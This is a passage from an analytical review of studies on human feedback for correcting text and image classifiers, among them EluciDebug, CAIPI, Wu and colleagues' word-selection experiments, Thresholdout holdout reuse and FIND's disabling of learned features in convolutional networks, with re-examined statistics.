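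On the clothing images, Teso and Kersting found that this penalty raised accuracy from 48% to 85%, slightly more than one counterexample per image did. With more counterexamples, CAIPI raised accuracy more than the penalty did. The penalty requires a model whose gradients can be calculated, while counterexamples work with any model but enlarge the training set.

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, involved a scientist in training a network for plant research. According to analytica-world's *Trust in AI but not blindly*, a trade-press account, the network detected a plant disease very accurately from images covering many wavelengths of light, but it used areas that plant experts considered irrelevant. After the corrections, its detection rate fell slightly, and it used areas the experts accepted. A small fall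 does not necessarily mean the correction failed. The cleaned newsgroup classifier also did worse on posts that shared the artefacts, but it did better on web pages that did not. Testing whether a correction has made a model more reliable requires data without the artefact.

### Letting users change the words and their weights

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes EluciDebug, which gives users more direct control over a naive Bayes text classifier. For each prediction, the program shows the important words and the proportion of labelled messages in each class. Users can correct the label, add or remove words, and drag the bars of a chart to change how much a word counts. The bars correspond to the classifier's parameters, so a change made while reading one message affects every message containing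 that word.

Kulesza and colleagues found that participants using EluciDebug understood their system 52% better than people using a traditional learning system, and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. The traditional system lacked both the explanations and the controls for words, so the result supports the combination but does not show how much either part contributed. EluciDebug also showed information about the whole model next to each explanation, so the evaluation did not test single-prediction explanations alone.

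Users may find it too hard to make fine adjustments to weights. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni cite research by Ghai and colleagues, which found that people, especially those without expertise, were poor at correcting explanations numerically. They tended to focus on the few features that differed most from what they expected and ignore the rest.

Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) varied explanations and feedback independently in *No Explainability without Accountability*. In each of two experiments, 180 crowdworkers reviewed 20 e-mails classified as being about hockey or baseball. Half saw the three words that most influenced each prediction. Within each half, a third gave no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected the label, and a third named the three words that should count most and the class they indicated.

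The researchers applied the feedback only after the sessions. They added the labelled e-mails to the training set, or raised a named word's weight by 20% for its class and lowered it by 20% for the other class.

| Average accuracy | Before feedback | After label feedback | After word feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on 16 e-mails | 76.5% | 83.6% | 86.2% |
| Classifier trained on 200 e-mails | 94.4% | 95.1% | 95.8% |

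Word feedback did somewhat better in both experiments, but people who gave it made about 60 choices of words, compared with 20 choices of labels. The experiments compared the two kinds of feedback for the same number of e-mails read, but not necessarily for the same time or effort. Most of the advantage over no feedback disappeared with the better classifier, much as it did in the earlier studies of word labels.

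Accuracy with and without the explanations differed by less than 0.2 percentage points, so they made almost no difference to the quality of the feedback. This counts against the idea that people need to see a model's reasons before they can improve it. But participants were naming useful words, which they could do from knowing the sports, and nobody asked them to mark misleading ones. To find a fault like "Posting", people need to know what the classifier relies on. The test e-mails also came from the same collection as the training e-mails, so removing such a fault would not have raised the measured accuracy.

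Participants wanted to correct more than labels. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the importance of being able to give feedback at 6.4 in the first experiment and 6.3 in the second, whether or not they had seen explanations. People who had given feedback by naming words expected the classifier to improve more than people who had given no feedback did. Those who had given labels did not expect more improvement, and several complained that they could not tell the classifier why it was wrong. With the weaker classifier, explanations increased people's frustration and feedback reduced it. Many participants also misunderstood what would happen next, and 53% of those who had given no feedback in the first experiment expected the classifier to correct an earlier mistake by itself.

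### How the field divided

Studies that start from single predictions differ in what they correct. The table below sorts the fifteen studies in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's survey by what people (or simulated users) saw and what they could change. Studies that accepted feedback on both words and labels are in the words column.

| Explanations shown | Words or their weights | Labels only | Something else |
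|---|---|---|---|
| Single predictions only (10 studies) | 4 | 3 | 3: where a model should focus, how to reason, how relevant a training example is |
| Single predictions and the whole model (3 studies) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| The whole model only (2 studies) | 0 | 0 | 2: replacement rules, learned features |

The first column contains both feature-level and prediction-level feedback. Ribeiro and colleagues deleted a marked word everywhere, Smith-Renner and colleagues changed its weight for every e-mail, and CAIPI used it to make extra copies of one example.

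Four of the fifteen studies used only simulated feedback, including three of the ten studies based on single predictions that collected nothing but labels. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found no study that tested which update method suits which task or type of model. They also cite a criticism by Lakkaraju and colleagues that many of the test faults are too easy because ordinary text cleaning could remove them.

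### Coverage, effort and faults that nobody sees

The *FIND* paper argues that people who see only single predictions miss how the model behaves overall. How much this matters depends on how common a fault is. The word "posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, so ten posts drawn at random have a 92% chance of including it. For a word that occurs in 1% of posts, the chance is only about 10%, and a person would have to read 299 posts to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Choosing posts by the importance of their words helps less with rare artefacts than with common ones, because a word that appears in few explanations usually gets a low overall importance. The newsgroup experiment therefore answers the objection for conspicuous faults but not for rare ones.

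Active learning can miss strong spurious features because it usually selects examples with uncertain predictions, and these features make predictions confident. A text whose only known word is "Keith" has a 0.95 probability of being atheist, so CAIPI would be unlikely to select it. A text with "Keith" and three religious words with weights of −1 would score exactly zero, so CAIPI might well select it. The method can therefore find false evidence when it conflicts with real evidence, but it may never reveal the fault if the two always agree in the available examples. As a future improvement, Teso and Kersting suggest selecting examples for the information in their explanations, along the lines of Ribeiro and colleagues' selection method.

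A person can find a fault without seeing any wrong predictions, but only if the explanation makes the fault visible. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, eight of them correct. Before seeing explanations, 12 students mentioned snow as a possible clue and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted it. All the students had taken a course in machine learning, and they already had a hint from the two wrong predictions. The result may therefore not carry over to less obvious faults or less experienced people.

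The effort of reading explanations is easier to justify. In the newsgroup experiment, people spent 3.6 minutes on at most 100 words, or a little over two seconds a word if all of them were different. That is about as fast as the word labelling in Raghavan and colleagues' study. Marking words in the newsgroup experiment took little time because each mark applied to the whole training set. A mark that affects only one example and its copies has to be repeated for other examples, unless the model generalises from it.

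Computing the explanations can take longer than reading them. LIME took up to three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a large random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) and about ten minutes to explain one by an image network. At those speeds, explaining a thousand predictions to choose the best ten would take up to 50 minutes for the forest and about a week for the network. Faster computers and other explanation methods reduce the time, but the program still has to compute many explanations that nobody will read. Ross and colleagues gave the difficulty of explaining whole datasets as one reason for using gradients instead.

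Over repeated rounds, a later correction can also undo the benefit of an earlier one. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend showing users how each change affects the whole model and letting them reverse it. EluciDebug's designers had proposed a similar approach. Seeing these effects gives people who correct single explanations some of the overview that the method otherwise lacks.

Work from 2025 explores corrections that contain more information than a list of irrelevant parts. *Talking Back* (2025) considers a program that challenges a user who has given two similar examples different labels. The user can answer that one property is much larger in the first example than in the second. Separate explanations of each example would not fully capture this difference. *Causal Explanations Over Time* (2025) proposes linking explanations to a causal model, so that a user's correction changes that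 model as well.

In *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025), 20 people taught a system joint physical activities and then corrected the program it had inferred. Their feedback addressed what the system had learned about the activity in general, so it was closer to feature-level feedback than to CAIPI. Eighteen of them found correcting the system easy. Most participants gave a single round of feedback, and the programs became 16.7% more complete on average. Correctness rose by 6.9%, but not significantly in statistical terms. The study is therefore better evidence that people could fill gaps in what the system had learned than that they could remove its mistakes.

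## How local decisions failed to improve sentiment classifiers

Several of the programs described so far let people change how a word counts in every text while looking at only one text. Wu and colleagues tested whether a series of such changes improves the classifier. They worked mainly on sentiment analysis, which means classifying texts such as film reviews as positive or negative, because almost anyone can tell whether a word sounds favourable.

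Wu and colleagues suspected that local decisions go wrong when people are over-confident or over-reliant. Over-confident people trust their own knowledge too much and drop a useful word because it means little to them. Over-reliant people follow on-screen feedback even when it reflects chance patterns in a small dataset. Stumpf and colleagues had earlier found that detailed explanations encourage over-reliance and that a lack of explanations encourages over-confidence, so changing how much people see may just replace one problem with the other.

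### How people weighed a word against a score

To learn how people decide, the first study asked a hundred crowdworkers each to judge whether 56 words were relevant to a program that classifies film reviews. Next to each word they saw ten short review fragments containing it and two scores between 50 and 100, presented as the program's performance with and without the word. The program did not exist, and Wu and colleagues made up the scores so that they could pair words of every strength with score changes of every size.

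They measured strength with SentiWordNet, a dictionary that rates how positive or negative words are, and ignored the direction. "Worst" and "amazing" both have a strength of 1, while "life" has 0.25. The 56 words included two for each combination of four strength levels and seven levels of score change, so some of the scores were absurd. For example, including "amazing" supposedly cut the program's performance from 94 to 52.

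A logistic regression fitted to the answers gives the log-odds that a participant would call a word relevant:

log-odds = −1.301 + 1.061 · ΔS + 3.464 · |P| − 0.621 · ΔS · |P|

Here ΔS is the score with the word minus the score without it, and |P| is the word's strength. The sigmoid function turns the result into a probability. Wu and colleagues normalised both ΔS and |P|. The table below shows what the formula implies if ΔS runs from −1 to 1 and |P| from 0 to 1.

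| Probability of calling the word relevant | Score strongly against the word | No difference in score | Score strongly for the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral word (strength 0) | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Very strong word (strength 1) | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

On these scales, a neutral word is more likely to be removed than kept even with the best possible score, and a strong word is very unlikely to be removed even with the worst. The last term in the formula is negative, so the score also has less effect on stronger words.

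Participants had reason to trust the word over the score. The instructions told them that the scores were only estimates and could be wrong, and scores like the one for "amazing" probably confirmed this. They rated the scores' accuracy at 2.95 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5, and those who thought the scores less accurate also considered them less important. Judging the words took only an ordinary knowledge of English. Participants took longer when the word and score disagreed, so they did notice the scores. Wu and colleagues expect people to rely more on scores in tasks where they have weaker intuitions, such as judging the metadata of images.

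### Fifty-six decisions about a real classifier

The second study used real classifiers and 25 people from a university who had taken a machine-learning course or built models. Each person started with a random forest trained on 400 film reviews. Its roughly 6,460 features were single words and phrases of two or three words. The program ranked the features by information gain and showed the top 56 one at a time, in the same interface as before. For each feature, it trained one forest with the feature and one without it, and displayed the F1 of both on a development set of 100 reviews. If the participant called the feature irrelevant, the program removed it and used the changed model for all later comparisons.

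| Average F1 | Before the 56 decisions | After them |
|---|---|---|
| Development set (100 reviews) | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| Test set (2,500 reviews) | 0.774 | 0.763 |

The fall on the test set was not statistically significant. If the decisions had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this extreme about 23% of the time (p = 0.230). The published figures are not quite consistent. The reported average change is −0.011 with a standard deviation of 0.019, which for 25 people would normally put the whole 95% confidence interval below zero, but the reported interval includes zero. Wu and colleagues sometimes write that practitioners degraded the models, but their significance test supports only the weaker conclusion that the decisions did not reliably improve them.

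Some participants improved their models, but the test F1 of those models rose and fell along the way. Wu and colleagues found nothing that distinguished these participants, such as the order of the words or how many they kept, and attributed the differences to chance.

The practitioners made their decisions much as the crowdworkers had. In the formula fitted to their answers, a word's strength has a coefficient of 3.270 and the score has one of 1.099. Afterwards, they rated the importance of their knowledge of the words at 4.24 out of 5 and that of the score at 1.96. They removed an average of 28.3 of the 56 words. Following the score would have meant removing 25.8, but only about 14.2 words were in both groups. Removing 28 words at random would have produced an overlap of about 13.

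### Why the development score rose

The two scores for a word differed by 0.04 to 0.05 on average. F1 is not the same as accuracy, but on 100 reviews this corresponds to roughly four or five more reviews classified correctly. Differences of this size easily arise by chance. Suppose two classifiers are equally good but disagree on 20 of the 100 reviews, and each is right about a disputed review half the time. One of them will lead by four or more reviews in about half of comparisons. If they disagreed at the same rate on 2,500 reviews, a lead of four percentage points would almost never happen by chance. The development set was therefore too small to measure the differences on which participants based their decisions.

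The scores suggest that much of what participants saw was noise. Removing a word whose score was unfavorable appeared to raise F1 by 0.043 on average. If these gains were real and independent, removing all 25.8 such words would raise F1 by about 1.1, but F1 cannot exceed 1. Gains can overlap when words carry similar information, so the sum does not prove that each gain was due to chance. Still, it would be surprising if removing one word out of 6,460 regularly made such a difference. Training a random forest also involves chance, so two forests trained on the same data can disagree about some reviews.

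Keeping the version with the higher development score partly selects for good luck on those 100 reviews. That luck affects later comparisons, because the program tests the next version on the same reviews, but it does not help with the 2,500 test reviews. The practitioners gave the score little weight in any one decision, but over 56 decisions a weak preference for lucky versions can raise the development score without improving the model.

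Over-confidence may also have contributed. The 56 words had the highest information gain, so many of them probably carried real evidence, yet the practitioners removed half. People were most likely to remove words that sounded neutral, but a neutral word can be informative in context. SentiWordNet rates "Oscar" as neutral, for example, although it can be high praise in a film review. The damage was limited because the program removed only the displayed feature, so if someone dropped "best", the forest could still use phrases such as "the best".

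The order of the decisions also matters, because a word's value depends on which other words are in the model. If "awful" and "terrible" tend to occur in the same reviews, removing either one may do the classifier little harm, while removing both does a lot. A participant who has removed "awful" sees a score indicating more harm from removing "terrible", but may ignore it because it seems unreliable. Each word came up only once, so participants could not reconsider "awful" after later decisions.

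### Simulated users with more patience

Perhaps 56 decisions are simply too few. To find out, Wu and colleagues simulated users who kept proposing changes until they had rejected 1,000 in a row. Three decision rules determined whether a user accepted a change. One considered only the strength of the words, another only the development score, and the third combined the two with weights from the practitioners' answers. The simulated users edited the model in one of three ways:

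- deleting features
- replacing a word with longer phrases that contain it, such as "destroy" with "destroy terrorism" and "destroy the movie"
- repairing documents, starting with the one the classifier got most badly wrong, by replacing or deleting features until the document had the right label, and then keeping or rejecting all the changes together

The simulations also covered three collections of texts (film reviews, tweets and e-mails that might be spam), three dataset sizes, three learning algorithms and four strengths of regularisation, the penalty or restriction that keeps a model simple. With 100 repetitions of each combination, there were 97,200 runs in total.

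| Condition | Average effect on test F1 |
|---|---|
| Each of the three decision rules | No significant effect |
| Each of the three ways of editing | No significant effect |
| Film reviews | Small gain (p = 0.044) |
| Tweets | Loss (p = 0.004) |
| E-mails | Loss (p = 0.002) |
| 500 texts for training and development | Gain (p < 0.001) |
| 1,000 texts | No significant effect |
| 5,000 texts | Loss (p < 0.001) |
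| Logistic regression | Loss (p < 0.01) |
| Random forest and support vector machine | No significant effect |
| Strongest regularisation | Gain (p < 0.001), but a poor final model |

With so many runs, even a tiny average effect can be statistically significant, so the p-values are a poor guide to how much the edits mattered. The changes in F1 also varied widely. Their standard deviation was about 0.019 with 500 texts, larger than the average change in the practitioners' study, and about 0.009 with 5,000 texts. A single user of a small dataset could therefore get a noticeably better or worse result than the average.

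The effect of dataset size agrees with the earlier finding that word labels help most when there are few labelled documents. In a pilot by Wu and colleagues with as few as five training texts, the edits also raised F1, but the classifiers did little better than guessing, and some had an F1 as low as 0.35. Strong regularisation had a similar result because it made the classifiers too simple to be competitive, with or without edits. In both cases the edits helped mainly because the model was bad to begin with.

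The size of the dataset affected the final F1 much more than the edits did, so Wu and colleagues suggest that people's time may be better spent labelling more data. The practitioners took 17 minutes on average, enough to label about 70 documents at the speed Raghavan and colleagues measured for news stories and newsgroup posts. Long film reviews would take more time.

The losses on e-mail are weaker evidence about people than the other results, because two of the three decision rules relied on how positive or negative a word is. That is a poor guide to whether an e-mail is spam, and a real person would use other knowledge. The rule that used only the score does not have this problem, but it did no better overall. That result partly replicates a 2003 study by Reunanen, which found that automatic feature selection guided by repeated cross-validation can give misleading results.

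Wu and colleagues expected repairing documents to be the worst of the three ways of editing, because fixing particular texts seemed likely to cause overfitting. They expected replacing words with phrases to be the best, but found no significant difference among the three. This result fits poorly with later work that cites the study as a warning against improving predictions one at a time, since the simulated users who did something close to that did no worse than the others. One likely reason is that these users kept a repair only if it passed the same decision rule as any other change, so they could reject a repair that fixed one document at the expense of the rest.

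### What the experiments did not compare

The simulated users, like the participants, edited only features. Even those who repaired documents did so by changing features for the whole model, without adding labels or training examples. The study therefore cannot show whether correcting features works better than correcting predictions.

Wu and colleagues also did not vary how much of the model people saw. The narrow view is a plausible reason for the failure, but a fair test would need a second group that made the same decisions with an overview of the model. The small development set, the difficulty of judging the task from single words, or the requirement that the program obey every decision completely might explain the result just as well. Kulesza and colleagues found that F1 generally improved as users of EluciDebug gave more feedback, but their program differed in several of these respects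 at once.

The test reviews came from the same collection as the training reviews, so removing a spurious feature would not have improved a participant's test score. The crowdworkers who repaired Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier had also seen only a few examples, but that classifier had an obvious fault that the web pages could expose. The sentiment classifiers had no known fault. Wu and colleagues' results therefore apply best to people who tune a working model for higher scores on similar data.

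The study also did not test what happens when people edit learned features, since none of its three algorithms was a neural network. A learned feature can account for much more of a model's evidence than one word in 6,460, so both good and bad decisions about it can have larger effects.

### Checking many models against the same data

One remedy Wu and colleagues suggest is changing how people use the development set, since repeated checks against the same data can lead to overfitting. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrate the problem with an experiment much like word selection. They generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 random features each and assigned the labels at random, so no classifier could really be more than 50% accurate. Half the examples formed the training set and half the held-out set. They discarded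 every feature whose correlation with the label was weak in either half or had opposite signs in the two. From the rest, they selected the 500 features with the strongest correlations in the training set and had them vote. The resulting classifier was still over 63% accurate on both sets.

To prevent this, Dwork and colleagues let people query the held-out set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout:

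1. The analyst submits something to check, such as the accuracy of a new model.
2. The algorithm calculates it on the training set and on the held-out set.
3. If the two results differ by less than a threshold, which the algorithm varies slightly at random, it returns the training result. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out result with some random noise added and subtracts one from a fixed budget.
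5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

An analyst can therefore make very many checks, as long as few of them reveal a gap between the two sets. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting.

Dwork and colleagues' method would not have fixed the practitioners' study as it stood. The main theorem requires a held-out set of about five million examples to keep every answer to 56 queries within five percentage points of the truth, with 95% certainty and a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues do not intend the theoretical values for direct use, and they chose looser settings for their own experiment, but even there the held-out set had 10,000 examples rather than 100. A random forest also tends to classify its own training data almost perfectly, so the training and held-out results would nearly always be far apart and the budget would soon run out. The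 theorem allows other estimates in place of the training result, so a designer could use cross-validation on the training set instead.

Reusing the same data does not always cause serious overfitting. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), a study of about a hundred prediction contests on Kaggle found little sign of it, although *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) had earlier cited Kaggle contests as clear evidence of it. Image classifiers also do worse on new versions of two standard test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) explains that most of the difference comes from a distribution shift between the old and new images. Automatic searches for good training settings also compare many models on the same data, yet *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) finds no overfitting to the validation score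 in about 60% of runs.

The size of the test set probably explains much of the contrast with the practitioners' study, since standard test sets usually have at least 10,000 examples. According to *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), the worst possible overfitting grows with √(i/N), where i is the number of models tested and N is the number of examples. By that measure, testing 56 models on 100 reviews is as risky as testing 5,600 on 10,000. The worst case requires someone to exploit the scores deliberately, which the practitioners did not do. But sentiment analysis has only two classes, which also makes overfitting easier. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) found that a large number of classes makes this type of overfitting much harder.

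### Separating a person's knowledge from the model's

A person can cause overfitting without seeing any test scores. *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (Daee, Peltola and colleagues, 2017) describes how a program can count its training data twice. The program shows someone a pattern from the data, the person repeats it as feedback, and the program treats the feedback as independent evidence. A separate validation set does not solve the problem if people see its results and respond to them, because it then effectively becomes another training set.

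Daee and colleagues correct for this by estimating what the person knew beforehand. Their model predicts star ratings from the words in reviews of kitchen products, and for each word it estimates the probability m that the word is relevant. A person sees m and replies with a probability u. If the person combines the two sources of information rationally, according to Bayes' theorem, the strength of their own evidence is the ratio of the odds:

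L = [u / (1 − u)] / [m / (1 − m)]

Someone who repeats the model's estimate has an L of 1 and adds no information. The table below applies this to three words from the experiment, using the participants' average answers and treating each word separately.

| Word | Model's estimate (m) | Average answer (u) | L | Result if the answer counts as independent evidence | Result after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
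| "best" | 0.89 | 0.90 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| "buy this" | 0.70 | 0.77 | 1.4 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| "recommend" | 0.16 | 0.74 | 14.9 | 0.35 | 0.74 |

The correction makes the person's answer the final probability instead of combining it with the model's own estimate. Without the correction, a person's agreement makes the model almost certain about "best". The correction also gives more weight to real disagreement, as the figures for "recommend" show.

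Daee and colleagues analysed data from 45 of the experiment's 48 participants. Each participant used sliders to rate the relevance of up to 70 words. The sliders all started at zero for 23 people and at the model's estimates for the other 22. The researchers trained the model on 500 reviews, with 824 words as features, and tested it on 4,649 other reviews.

| Mean squared error on the test reviews (lower is better) | No feedback | Feedback | Feedback with the correction |
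|---|---|---|---|
| Sliders started at zero | 1.835 | 1.749 | – |
| Sliders started at the model's estimates | 1.835 | 1.744 | 1.705 |

The correction reduced the error for all 22 people who had seen the estimates. On average, their answers correlated with the estimates at 0.46, compared with 0.33 for people who had not seen them, and the correction lowered their correlation to about zero. It also reduced the error more, on average, for the 12 people who said they had considered the estimates than for the other ten. This supports the explanation that the data had counted twice. But some of the improvement may have come from the extra weight given to disagreement, and people do not always reason as the method assumes. For example, a slider that starts at 0.89 may influence an answer simply because people tend to stay close to the first number they see.

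Feedback on words reduced the error even without the correction, so people can improve a sentiment model this way. Several differences from Wu and colleagues' study may explain the better result. The model had fewer training reviews than features, participants expressed degrees of relevance, and the program combined their answers with the data as evidence. Participants also gave all their feedback in one round, without seeing any performance scores. Wu and colleagues recommend treating people's decisions as uncertain suggestions, and propose that programs could revisit earlier decisions and reweigh those that conflict.

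### Wider views and broader corrections

A wider view of the model is harder to evaluate, because people may examine more information without making better decisions. *Orbit*, which Wu co-wrote, comes from work on product search, where a ranking has to balance aims such as relevance and popularity. Twelve practitioners from a large technology company each did one task with Orbit and another in their usual programming notebooks. They tried an average of 10.8 different designs with Orbit and 3.8 in the notebooks. With Orbit they also made 12.4 checks beyond the overall scores and the example in the task, compared with 0.6 in the notebooks. The experiment did not measure whether the final rankings were better, since that depends on which aims a company values most.

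Wu and colleagues also want people to make broader corrections than keeping or dropping a word. In a classifier for texts about wildcats, adding a measure of similarity in meaning might work better than listing "tiger", "leopard" and many rarer names, because it would cover species that nobody listed. They recommend checking whether the training data are representative and sorting a model's errors by cause, because this work remains useful even if the model changes.

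Later systems accept these broader corrections, but they can also go too far. *FROTE* (2022) lets people state rules and adds training data that follow them. Beyond a certain amount of added data, which depends on the model and dataset, the loss in overall performance outweighs the gain in agreement with the rules. *Clarify* (2024) lets people without technical training describe a model's misconception in ordinary language. *Clarify* notes that people often struggle to state precisely what they know about images, even when they easily recognise what an image shows.

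## Switching off learned features in text classifiers

The participants in Wu and colleagues' study made decisions about words, which anyone can read. FIND (Feature Investigation and Disabling) shows people what the unnamed features inside a text classifier respond to and lets them switch features off. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues claim that collecting feedback on the model rather than on individual predictions helps to avoid local decision pitfalls. Their three experiments provide good evidence that people can repair a network by switching off features, but much less evidence that this kind of feedback helps to avoid those pitfalls.

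### From thirty features to thirty word clouds

FIND treats a network as a feature extractor, which turns a text into a list of numbers f, and a final layer, which turns those numbers into a probability for each class:

p = softmax(Wf + b)

W contains a weight for every combination of class and feature, and b contains a bias for each class. Softmax generalizes the sigmoid from two classes to any number. It raises e to the power of each class's score and divides each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

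The main experiments used a convolutional network as the feature extractor. It compares every short run of words in a text with learned patterns called filters. There were 30 filters, ten each for runs of two, three and four words, and each produced one feature. A filter gives every run a value of zero or more, and the network keeps only each filter's highest value in the text, so each feature reflects the phrase that best matches its filter.

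To find out which words produced a feature's value, FIND uses layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique first developed to produce heat maps for image classifiers. It works backwards through the network and divides each unit's relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. If unit k has relevance R(k), unit j receives

R(j ← k) = R(k) · z(j, k) / (ε + Σ z(j′, k))

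Here z(j, k) is the value of unit j times the weight of its connection to k, plus an equal share of k's bias. The sum covers all the units that feed into k, and ε is a constant (10⁻⁷) that makes the division more stable. The calculation usually starts from a class score to explain a prediction, but FIND starts it from a learned feature to explain what activates that feature.

Suppose a two-word filter processes "I love my new bike" and gives the four word pairs the values 0.9, 2.0, 0.3 and 0. The network keeps only the largest value, 2.0 for "love my", so that pair gets all the relevance. If "love" contributed 1.5 and "my" 0.5, those are their relevance scores, and the other three words get zero.

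For a convolutional network, FIND collects the winning phrases from all the training texts and draws one word cloud per feature, with larger type for phrases that gave the feature a higher value. One published cloud contains "love love", "love my" and "loves his". A cloud summarises how a feature behaves across the training set, but it can't show phrases that would activate the feature only in other texts.

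### Masking one feature

Ten crowdworkers look at each word cloud and choose the class it fits, or answer that it fits none in particular. The question does not mention how the model uses the feature. Afterwards, the researchers compare the answers with the weights in W and disable the feature if the two disagree. To do this they add a mask, Q:

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each weight by the matching entry in Q. All entries start at 1, and disabling a feature sets its column to 0. The program then freezes the feature extractor and trains the final layer further on the original training data, so the model can make full use of the remaining features. With two classes, the final layer has 60 weights and two biases, compared with 27,030 parameters in the filters.

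One feature from a restaurant-review classifier had a weight of 0.209 for the positive class and 0.385 for the negative class. With two classes, only the difference matters, so the model treated the feature as evidence of a negative review. Some crowdworkers thought its word cloud was positive. If a favourable review gave this feature a value of 2, and the rest of the network favoured the positive class by 0.2, the feature would add 0.352 in favour of the negative class and the model would misclassify the review.

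| | Before | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| Feature's effect on the positive class's lead | 2 × (0.209 − 0.385) = −0.352 | 0 |
| Positive class's total lead | −0.152 | +0.2 |
| Probability that the review is positive | 0.46, wrong | 0.55, right |

These figures leave out the retraining, which would also change the other weights. Masking corrects the prediction but discards evidence. If the phrases in the cloud do indicate a positive review, reversing the two weights would have been a better repair, but FIND can only keep or remove a feature.

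### Whether people can recognise useful features

The first experiment tested whether crowdworkers could judge features from word clouds. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained networks on very little data, so that some features would be useful and others would reflect chance patterns. They trained some networks on 500 Yelp restaurant reviews to classify reviews as positive or negative, and others on 100 Amazon product reviews to sort reviews into four categories.

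For Yelp, each answer gave a feature between −2 and 2 points, with 2 meaning that its word cloud mostly conveyed the sentiment the model used the feature to predict. The researchers asked a simpler question for the four product categories. They averaged the ten answers for each feature, ranked the 30 features and split them into groups of ten, from A (best) to C (worst). They then disabled each group and each pair of groups.

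They also tried recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and carry information from each word to the next. The table shows macro F1, averaged over three networks of each kind.

| Features disabled | Convolutional, Yelp | Convolutional, Amazon | Recurrent, Yelp | Recurrent, Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 0.820 |
| C | 0.743 | 0.821 | 0.793 | 0.817 |
| B | 0.710 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.801 |
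| A | 0.676 | 0.744 | 0.798 | 0.796 |
| B and C | 0.705 | 0.754 | 0.769 | 0.752 |
| A and C | 0.678 | 0.669 | 0.787 | 0.754 |
| A and B | 0.599 | 0.556 | 0.763 | 0.734 |

In the convolutional networks, the rankings predicted the drops in performance well. Disabling group A reduced performance most on both tasks, and disabling group C reduced it least. People could therefore tell which features the model's performance depended on without access to its weights or scores.

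It is less certain that they improved the model. Disabling group C raised the Yelp score by only 0.011, and the standard deviation across the three networks was about 0.04. The published macro F1 also seems not to be the usual average of the class scores. Before any features were disabled, F1 was 0.758 for negative reviews and 0.666 for positive ones, which average 0.712 rather than the published 0.732. The usual average gives a larger gain, from 0.712 to 0.742, but this is still based on only three networks. Disabling group C slightly lowered the score on the Amazon reviews.

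The Amazon results also show how much the value of a feature depends on the others. Disabling group C alone lowered the score by 0.008, but disabling it in addition to group A lowered it by another 0.075. Disabling groups A and B lowered the score by 0.085 and 0.044 separately and by 0.273 together. A crowdworker judging one cloud can't know whether another feature carries the same evidence, as "awful" and "terrible" may in a sentiment classifier.

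The rankings were less reliable for the recurrent networks, at least on Yelp, where disabling the ten best-rated features barely reduced performance and disabling the middle ten reduced it more. On Amazon, the three groups were still in the expected order, though the differences were small. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suspect that the word clouds were the problem. A feature in these networks can be positive or negative and can depend on words throughout the text, so the researchers drew two clouds for each feature, one showing the three words with the highest relevance in each text and the other the three with the lowest. These clouds leave out word order and may misrepresent what the feature does.

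The recurrent networks also had a lot of duplicate information, which can make faults hard to remove. On Yelp, disabling 20 of the 30 features never reduced performance by more than 0.036.

### Gender bias in two classifiers

In the second experiment, the fault was known. The first dataset contained short online biographies of surgeons and nurses, and the task was to predict each person's occupation. Most of the surgeons were men and most of the nurses were women, so a classifier could use gender as a shortcut and misclassify female surgeons and male nurses.

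Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues measured the bias with two gaps. The false positive equality difference is

FPED = |FPR − FPR(male)| + |FPR − FPR(female)|

FPR is the false positive rate over all the texts, and the other two rates cover texts that mention men and texts that mention women, respectively. If "nurse" is the positive class, the false positive rate is the share of surgeons the model classifies as nurses. The false negative equality difference (FNED) is calculated the same way from the share of nurses classified as surgeons. Suppose the model misclassifies 2% of the surgeons in texts mentioning men, 20% in texts mentioning women and 7% overall. The false positive equality difference is then 0.05 + 0.13 = 0.18, which equals the difference between the two group rates because the overall rate lies between them.

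Neither gap measures how good a classifier is, since one that labelled everyone a surgeon would have gaps of zero. The researchers assigned texts to groups by looking for words such as "she", "brother" and "husband", so a woman's biography that mentions her husband counts towards both groups.

The second dataset, collected by Waseem and Hovy, contains texts labelled as abusive or not abusive. Classifiers trained on it tend to treat harmless texts about women as abusive. For both datasets, crowdworkers assigned each feature to one of the two classes or answered "it could be either". The researchers disabled a feature if the majority did not choose the class the model used it for. The instructions firmly told crowdworkers not to treat gender words as evidence for either class.

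| | Features disabled (average) | Macro F1 | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, original | 0 | 0.950 | 0.250 | 0.338 |
| Biographies, crowd's answers | 11.33 | 0.934 | 0.163 | 0.149 |
| Biographies, one annotator | 12 | 0.933 | 0.118 | 0.085 |
| Abuse, original | 0 | 0.783 | 0.232 | 0.212 |
| Abuse, crowd's answers | 12 | 0.770 | 0.303 | 0.220 |
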